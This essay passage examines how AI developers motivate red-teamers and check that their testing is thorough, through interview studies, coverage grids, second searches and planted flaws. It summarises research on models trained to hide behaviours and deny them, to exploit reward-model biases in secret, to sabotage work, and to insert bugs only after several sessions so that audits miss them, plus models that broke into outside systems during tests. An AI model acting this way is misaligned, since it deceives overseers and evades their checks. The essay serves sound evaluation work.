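A later group gave more professional reasons. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Some had become interested after seeing users trick chatbots and post the results. Others wanted to improve a technical method, check models against the EU's AI Act, or fix the weaknesses that attacks reveal. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part, so the study shows more about the motives of academics than of company staff.

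One interviewee, who had trained in machine learning, disliked a large part of the work and felt that rewriting prompts "does not contribute much in terms of technology". Alvarado Garcia and colleagues connect this with the machine learning community's values, such as efficiency and novelty. Researchers build careers on new methods, and repeatedly rewording prompts does not lead to publications. People who move from that community into a developer's evaluation team may bring these values with them, before any manager has offered them a reward.

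Red-teamers who value a kind of test also don't necessarily do it. The interviewees stressed that good red-teaming should cover conversations of several turns, but 19 of the 22 worked only on single messages. Cost or habit could explain this just as well as motivation. Dana would have missed the one flaw she found if she had tested only single messages.

### The strain of doing it well

No survey of job satisfaction among evaluators at AI developers appears to exist. The closest substitute is *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023. The participants moderated online content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and many did more than one. Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did any red-teaming, so percentages for red-teamers would mean little, but their comments are useful.

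Several red-teamers described moral injury, lasting guilt or shame from doing or witnessing something that violates one's values. One had to read white supremacist blogs and learn how their writers talk in order to test a model. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful material, the worse they could feel about themselves.

The experiments on praise are hard to apply directly to red-teamers. People generally don't mind hearing that they are good at Soma puzzles, but a red-teamer may not enjoy hearing that she is good at getting a model to produce racist abuse. Information about her competence could be unwelcome even if her manager puts no pressure on her.

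Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, attribute the strain of red-teaming to role-playing. A content moderator looks at harmful material made by others, whereas a red-teamer plays the person who wants it, helps to create it, records what happened and starts again. The paper draws on research into other professions and has no new data on red-teamers. Some of its better evidence comes from a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner, although they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker when they communicated with her only by text, as red-teamers often do with AI models.

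Not all red-teamers experience this strain. Pendse and colleagues note that people who red-teamed for Anthropic felt positively about the task. When Zhang and colleagues held workshops to check their findings, participants were least inclined to confirm a set of problems that included moral injury, although only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester. The strain probably depends on the material. Someone who spends nine days on network attacks sees less that is upsetting than someone who tests for child abuse. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) still describes psychological research on red-teamers as limited.

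Strain can also look like lost motivation. An evaluator who runs a few prompts about sexual violence and quickly moves on may care about the result as much as ever but be unable to face any more. A bonus would be a worse remedy for this than psychological support, but most of the companies that Ren and colleagues heard about gave no formal support of that kind. "We have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health," one red-teamer said. At another company, men who disliked testing for AI-generated pornography left or moved to other work, and managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they thought less likely to quit.

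Many participants in Zhang and colleagues' study wanted more recognition. One complained that other people notice red-teaming only "when something goes wrong". Another content worker saw no promotions or career path, and expected to learn new skills and leave. Workers also disliked it when managers measured them by hours or by the amount of material they got through, and preferred measures that accounted for the severity of the material and what their work achieved. Some stayed motivated by finding out how many children their reports had helped to save, but this information was often too sensitive to share. Red-teamers face a similar obstacle, because companies ask or require many of them to keep the flaws they find confidential.

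These comments suggest that evaluators might value a trophy less than evidence that their work had an effect. They don't show that such evidence would make anyone test more carefully. Researchers could ask evaluators about this directly, using questions from the interview guide in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) about what motivates practitioners or their organisations to run evaluations, and whether any incentive would make those evaluations more thorough.

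### What automation leaves for people to do

In 2023, several of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed were confident that machines would not take over their work. One said that "no amount of automation" could match human judgement of nuance. The red-teamers in China were more hopeful about automation. Of the 15 whom Ren and colleagues asked, 11 expected a lot from automated testing but avoided relying on it, and some called the existing tools inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

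Red-teaming has since become more automated. Most of the exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2026 used automated attackers. However, a count of published work doesn't show how many people have red-teaming jobs, and people still write the automated attackers' instructions.

No study appears to have measured whether automation makes evaluators more or less interested in their work. The interviews suggest that it could do either, depending on which tasks it takes over. The researcher who disliked rewriting prompts would presumably be glad to leave that to a program. The people who attacked models for fun would lose the pleasure of trying odd ideas by hand and seeing what came back.

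Who decides to automate may also matter. The contractor whose boss wanted the defenders to win struggled to find enough convincing misinformation to test a model. He realised that ChatGPT could rewrite one false story into many versions, his colleagues adopted the method, and the outnumbered red team began to lead the exercises. He had chosen the tool himself and it made his team better at its job, so self-determination theory would predict that his interest grew. Under the same theory, a tool that management imposed would be less likely to have that effect.

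Automation could ease the emotional strain of red-teaming but make the work feel less like one's own. A red-teamer in Zhang and colleagues' study liked using a prepared list of prompts because he could tell himself, "okay, I didn't come up with this". Thinking this way protects people from guilt when a prompt is vile, but they might also take less pride in a clever prompt.

If Dana's automated attacker becomes better than she is at inventing attacks, her job will mostly be deciding which risks it should cover, reading logs and writing down what it did not test. Few people would do those things for fun, so her motivation would depend less on enjoying the puzzle and more on believing that the work protects someone.

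## How could a developer recognise thorough testing rather than striking results?

A company that wants to reward an evaluator for a careful search first has to know that she made one. Her manager could review a record of what she covered, have someone else search too, or plant flaws and see whether she finds them. The manager would learn more from these checks than from the number of flaws she found, which can't establish that she searched carefully.

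### A record of the search

Before testing starts, the team can draw up a grid of what to test. In the hospital case, there were three kinds of request, two languages, short and long conversations, and a choice between a chat window and an agent, which makes 24 combinations. If Dana tried every kind of request in English through the chat window, at both lengths, she covered 6 of them. That may be respectable for nine days' work, but her manager could not have worked it out from her total of 4,000 prompts. Each combination also needs a note on how she searched it and why she stopped, because otherwise it could be marked as covered after a single careless prompt.

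A grid shows only the gaps that somebody thought of. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The company's pre-release testing had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Its testers had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope, so a grid of their tests would have had no square for it. Anthropic has since added such a test. A team could also set aside some time to search for gaps outside the grid.

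Dana also needs a way to decide when she has tested enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stopping rule. After each test, the team calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next use of the system will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The team stops testing when this limit falls below a level it chose in advance.

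The simplest case shows the idea. If 1% of uses led to a failure, the chance that 300 random tests would all miss it is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

A team that planned 300 tests and saw no failures can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. But if the team checks after every test and stops as soon as it likes the answer, it has many chances to get lucky, so the 95% figure is too high. Li and colleagues' method stays valid however often the team checks, though in this simple case it would need more than 300 tests to reach the same conclusion.

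With such a rule, an evaluator who finds no failures can still report an upper limit on the failure rate. However, the tests have to be a random sample of what users will do, or differ from one in a known way. Dana's attempts build on each other, and the attacker she imitates is not a typical user. A limit of 1% would also be far too loose for a catastrophic failure in a model with millions of users. The rule therefore seems better suited to accidents in everyday use than to deliberate attacks.

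### A second search

Suppose the company gives Tom the same model and the same nine days, but doesn't show him Dana's results. This time he works hard. Dana finds 12 flaws and Tom finds 10, and 6 of them are on both lists. Dana has found 60% of Tom's flaws. If she has also found 60% of all the flaws in the model, the total is about

12 / 0.6 = 20.

Between them they have found 16, so about 4 remain.

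This works only if the two searches are independent. If Dana and Tom both go for the easy flaws, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which a language model searched, in three separate runs, for flaws planted in models that predict patient outcomes. In one of those models, for example, the effect of age on the predicted risk of death was reversed. The language model found nine of the flaws in every run but missed another in all three, although an audit script caught it. Comparing only the three runs would not have revealed that flaw.

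People can share blind spots too. According to *Security practices in AI development* (2025), repeating a red-teaming exercise may not widen its coverage if the organisers choose the team in the same way. A developer would probably learn more from a second tester with different training or tools than from one who works just like Dana. To limit the cost, it could repeat a random fraction of its tests, as engineers did when they re-checked pollution auditors in Gujarat.

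### Planted flaws

A company can also train known flaws into a copy of the model that it will never release, then count how many the testers find. Software engineers used the same method with ordinary bugs in the 1970s.

If testers find 6 of 10 planted flaws and 12 real ones, the company can estimate that they found 60% of the real flaws. That implies there are 20 real flaws, 8 of which the testers missed.

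Ten planted flaws are a small sample, though. Testers who find 6 of 10 could plausibly have a true success rate between 26% and 88%, which would put the number of real flaws between 14 and 46. The estimate also assumes that planted and real flaws are equally hard to find.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how badly that assumption can fail. The researchers trained 14 hidden behaviours into language models, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and had an AI agent look for them with various tools. The agent identified the behaviour 51% of the time in models that had learned it from documents describing it and had then been trained not to confess. It succeeded only 22% of the time in models that had learned the same behaviours from example conversations and had received more effective training against confessing. For a team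 with 12 real findings, the first rate would imply about 23 real flaws and the second about 54.

Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely in training. If so, a company that relies on planted flaws will tend to overestimate its testing.

Even a rough success rate on planted flaws helps Dana's manager interpret a null result, because it gives an estimate of *d*, the chance that a test finds an existing flaw. If a model has a 30% chance of a serious flaw and the testers find 60% of planted flaws, a null result lowers that chance to about 15%.

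### Anthropic's hidden-objective exercise

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and then had four teams try to find out what it was. The model had learned to exploit known biases in the program that scores a model's answers during training, and the researchers had also trained it not to reveal this. Three of the teams found the objective.

The team that failed may have been just as diligent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success depended heavily on access to samples of the model's training data, which the losing team did not have. If a company graded its evaluators on finding planted flaws without giving them equal access, the grades would partly reflect differences in access.

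In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. They gave an auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. With the help of an automated agent, the auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because evidence about the other two got lost among some 2,100 transcripts for each model. The auditor found that evidence by reading the transcripts the agent scored as most worrying. This was an easy case because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Still, it suggests that reading transcripts is worth rewarding, even though it's one of the least visible parts of the job.

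The test set also included two harmless models. If every model had a planted flaw, testers could do well by always reporting one. Including some harmless models lets a company check for false alarms and give credit for a null result that it knows to be correct.

Planted flaws can also reveal a weakness in the method that no amount of effort would fix. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the company's audits caught the misbehaving models in all its earlier exercises but missed the one in the latest exercise. That model put bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. The exercises tested how well auditing works and did not measure how being tested affected anyone's motivation.

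### Four ways to reward the same team

Suppose Dana's company is choosing among four schemes for its evaluation team. No study appears to have compared them, so the predictions below are inferences from experiments and from other jobs.

| Scheme | What it depends on | Information or control? | Thoroughness | Honesty | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly prize for the most severe finding | Severity, colleagues' findings and luck | Mostly control | More searching where severe flaws are likely, less elsewhere | Temptation to exaggerate or delay findings | Fair for the shift in effort, disputed for loss of interest |
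| Private note on how a tester's work changed a decision | A real decision that used the work | Mostly information | Small gain | Small gain, if notes also follow null results | Fairly good for interest, weak for thoroughness |
| Promotion criteria that credit coverage and well-documented null results | The record of the search and a manager's judgement of it | Either, depending on how managers use them | Wider coverage, possibly shallow | Fuller accounts of what was not tested | Weak to fair |
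| Team bonus for releasing on time | The date | Control | Less searching, especially near the deadline | Pressure to play down late findings | Fair for honesty, weak for motivation |

The monthly prize, unlike a bonus for each finding, can give Dana a reason to delay reporting a flaw. If she finds a serious one on the 20th and hears that a colleague has found a worse one, she could win next month by keeping quiet until then. She would also have a reason not to share promising leads. Psychologists still disagree about rewards for outperforming other people, so it is hard to predict whether the prize would reduce her interest in testing. The economists' multitask model gives a clearer prediction of how the prize would affect where she searches.

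A manager could write privately to Dana, "We released the chat version because of your search, and held back the agent because you told us you hadn't tested it." This is as easy to write after a null result as after a finding. Dana learns what her work led to, which is the kind of evidence some content moderators and red-teamers said they wanted. The note also doesn't suggest that she did more than the company expected, a suggestion that may explain why surprise certificates backfired among Californian pupils. But the note has to be true, and a kind note won't solve the problem if the manager can't name any decision that the tester's work affected.

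Promotion criteria reward parts of the job that the prize neglects, so Dana's long report would count for more than the one-line version. They also offer steady support, which seemed to help in the auditing experiments, while a one-off good appraisal may have backfired. Evaluators could still find the criteria controlling if managers treat them as a checklist, and promotions are scarce enough to turn colleagues into rivals.

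The bonus for releasing on time is the worst of the four for safety. Suppose each of eight team members would receive $3,000, and Dana finds a flaw on the last afternoon. If she reports it and delays the release, she loses $3,000 and her colleagues lose $21,000. She might readily give up her own share but hesitate to make her friends lose theirs. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, where auditors reported far more truthfully once the factories no longer chose and paid them, although that reform changed several things at once. Such a bonus would also be hard to reconcile with the EU Code's Measure 8.3, which favours incentives for unbiased assessment.

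The note and the promotion criteria look like the best combination. The criteria make it safe for an ambitious evaluator to spend time on searches that may find nothing, and the note gives her a reason to think those searches matter.

### Advice on motivating a red team

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) recommends something closer to the prize. It describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse low. The developer measures how long red-teamers take to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and uses this to estimate how much effort real attackers would need. The argument therefore depends partly on the red team's motivation, because a half-hearted team would take longer and make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

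They give two reasons why that motivation might be weak. Red-teamers who work for the developer or own equity in it may not want to get in the way of a release, and anyone may get bored and stop looking for new attacks. They propose the following:

- Contractors get a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the level of risk that the evaluation measures.
- Members of the public who take part through a bug bounty are paid only for requests they get past the safeguards.
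- The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the others, which "keeps contractors on their toes".
- Contractors hold no equity and have no other large stake in the release.

The advice on equity is sound, and easier to follow with contractors than with employees. The advice on dropping weak performers is more doubtful. Clymer and colleagues offer no evidence that it makes people search better, and cognitive evaluation theory predicts that a constant threat of removal would feel controlling. A contractor worried about being dropped also has good reason to stick to attacks that usually work.

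Their plan suits its purpose better than it would suit Dana's job. The contractors all attack the same safeguards with the same set of requests, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing Dana and Tom, who test different models. The contractors also don't have to look for dangers that aren't on the list.

Another of their suggestions, which might work well for staff evaluators, is to score red-teamers by their weakest category. Someone who gets nine requests through in each of two categories and none in a third scores 0, while someone who gets four through in each of the three scores 4. A company could apply the same idea to coverage by judging a test on its least-searched important area. Dana could then no longer improve her standing by spending more time on the attacks she enjoys.

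### Gaming, surveillance and idleness

Testers can game all of these measures. They can fill a grid with token attempts, or learn to spot traces of how flaws were planted instead of looking for the flaws themselves. In *AuditBench*, one of the agent's tools had the model continue pieces of raw text. The agent succeeded in 87% of runs with this tool on some of the models that had learned from documents. The tool probably worked by bringing out traces of those documents, and a real flaw might leave no such traces.

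A company can make its scores harder to game by varying how it plants flaws and by repeating some tests without warning. Suppose it repeats the tests from one report in five, chosen at random, and this always exposes tests that were never run. Someone who invents tests in ten reports then has an 11% chance of escaping detection. Repeating tests is less likely to catch work that is real but shallow, which is a reason to tie pay only loosely to the scores, so that testers have less to gain from gaming them.

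Planted flaws can also feel like surveillance. An evaluator who suspects that any model might be a trap set by her manager may feel distrusted, and self-determination theory predicts that she would then care less about the work. But planted flaws may also motivate her. Gerald Weinberg, who in 1970 proposed planting bugs in software, took the idea from radar stations, where real aircraft were so rare that operators needed occasional false ones to stay alert. He thought programmers would be more motivated if they knew there was something to find. The same may be true of an evaluator after months of null results, since a planted flaw gives her a rare chance to learn whether she is good at her job.

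Evaluators' reaction would probably depend on how the company runs the exercise. It could tell them that some models contain planted flaws without saying which, let them help design the flaws, report results for the team rather than for individuals, and go through the flaws they missed with them afterwards. None of this has been tested on evaluators. There is also a trade-off, because people who know for certain that they are in an exercise may search harder than usual, and the company would then measure their best work instead of their normal work.

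Finally, a company that rewards null results may reward people who do nothing. Credit should therefore go to the documented search, not the null result itself. If the team also rules out uninformative results by a standard set in advance, Tom's two days would earn no credit.

Planted flaws also help a company recognise thorough testing. In the earlier example, a thorough tester caught nine flaws in ten and a perfunctory one caught one in ten. Suppose the company plants three flaws of the same difficulty and expects each tester to find at least two. The thorough tester would pass 97% of the time and the perfunctory one 3% of the time. Real colleagues seldom differ this much. If one usually finds 60% of flaws and the other 40%, they would pass 65% and 35% of the time, and the company would need to plant many more flaws before it could fairly penalise anyone for a low score.
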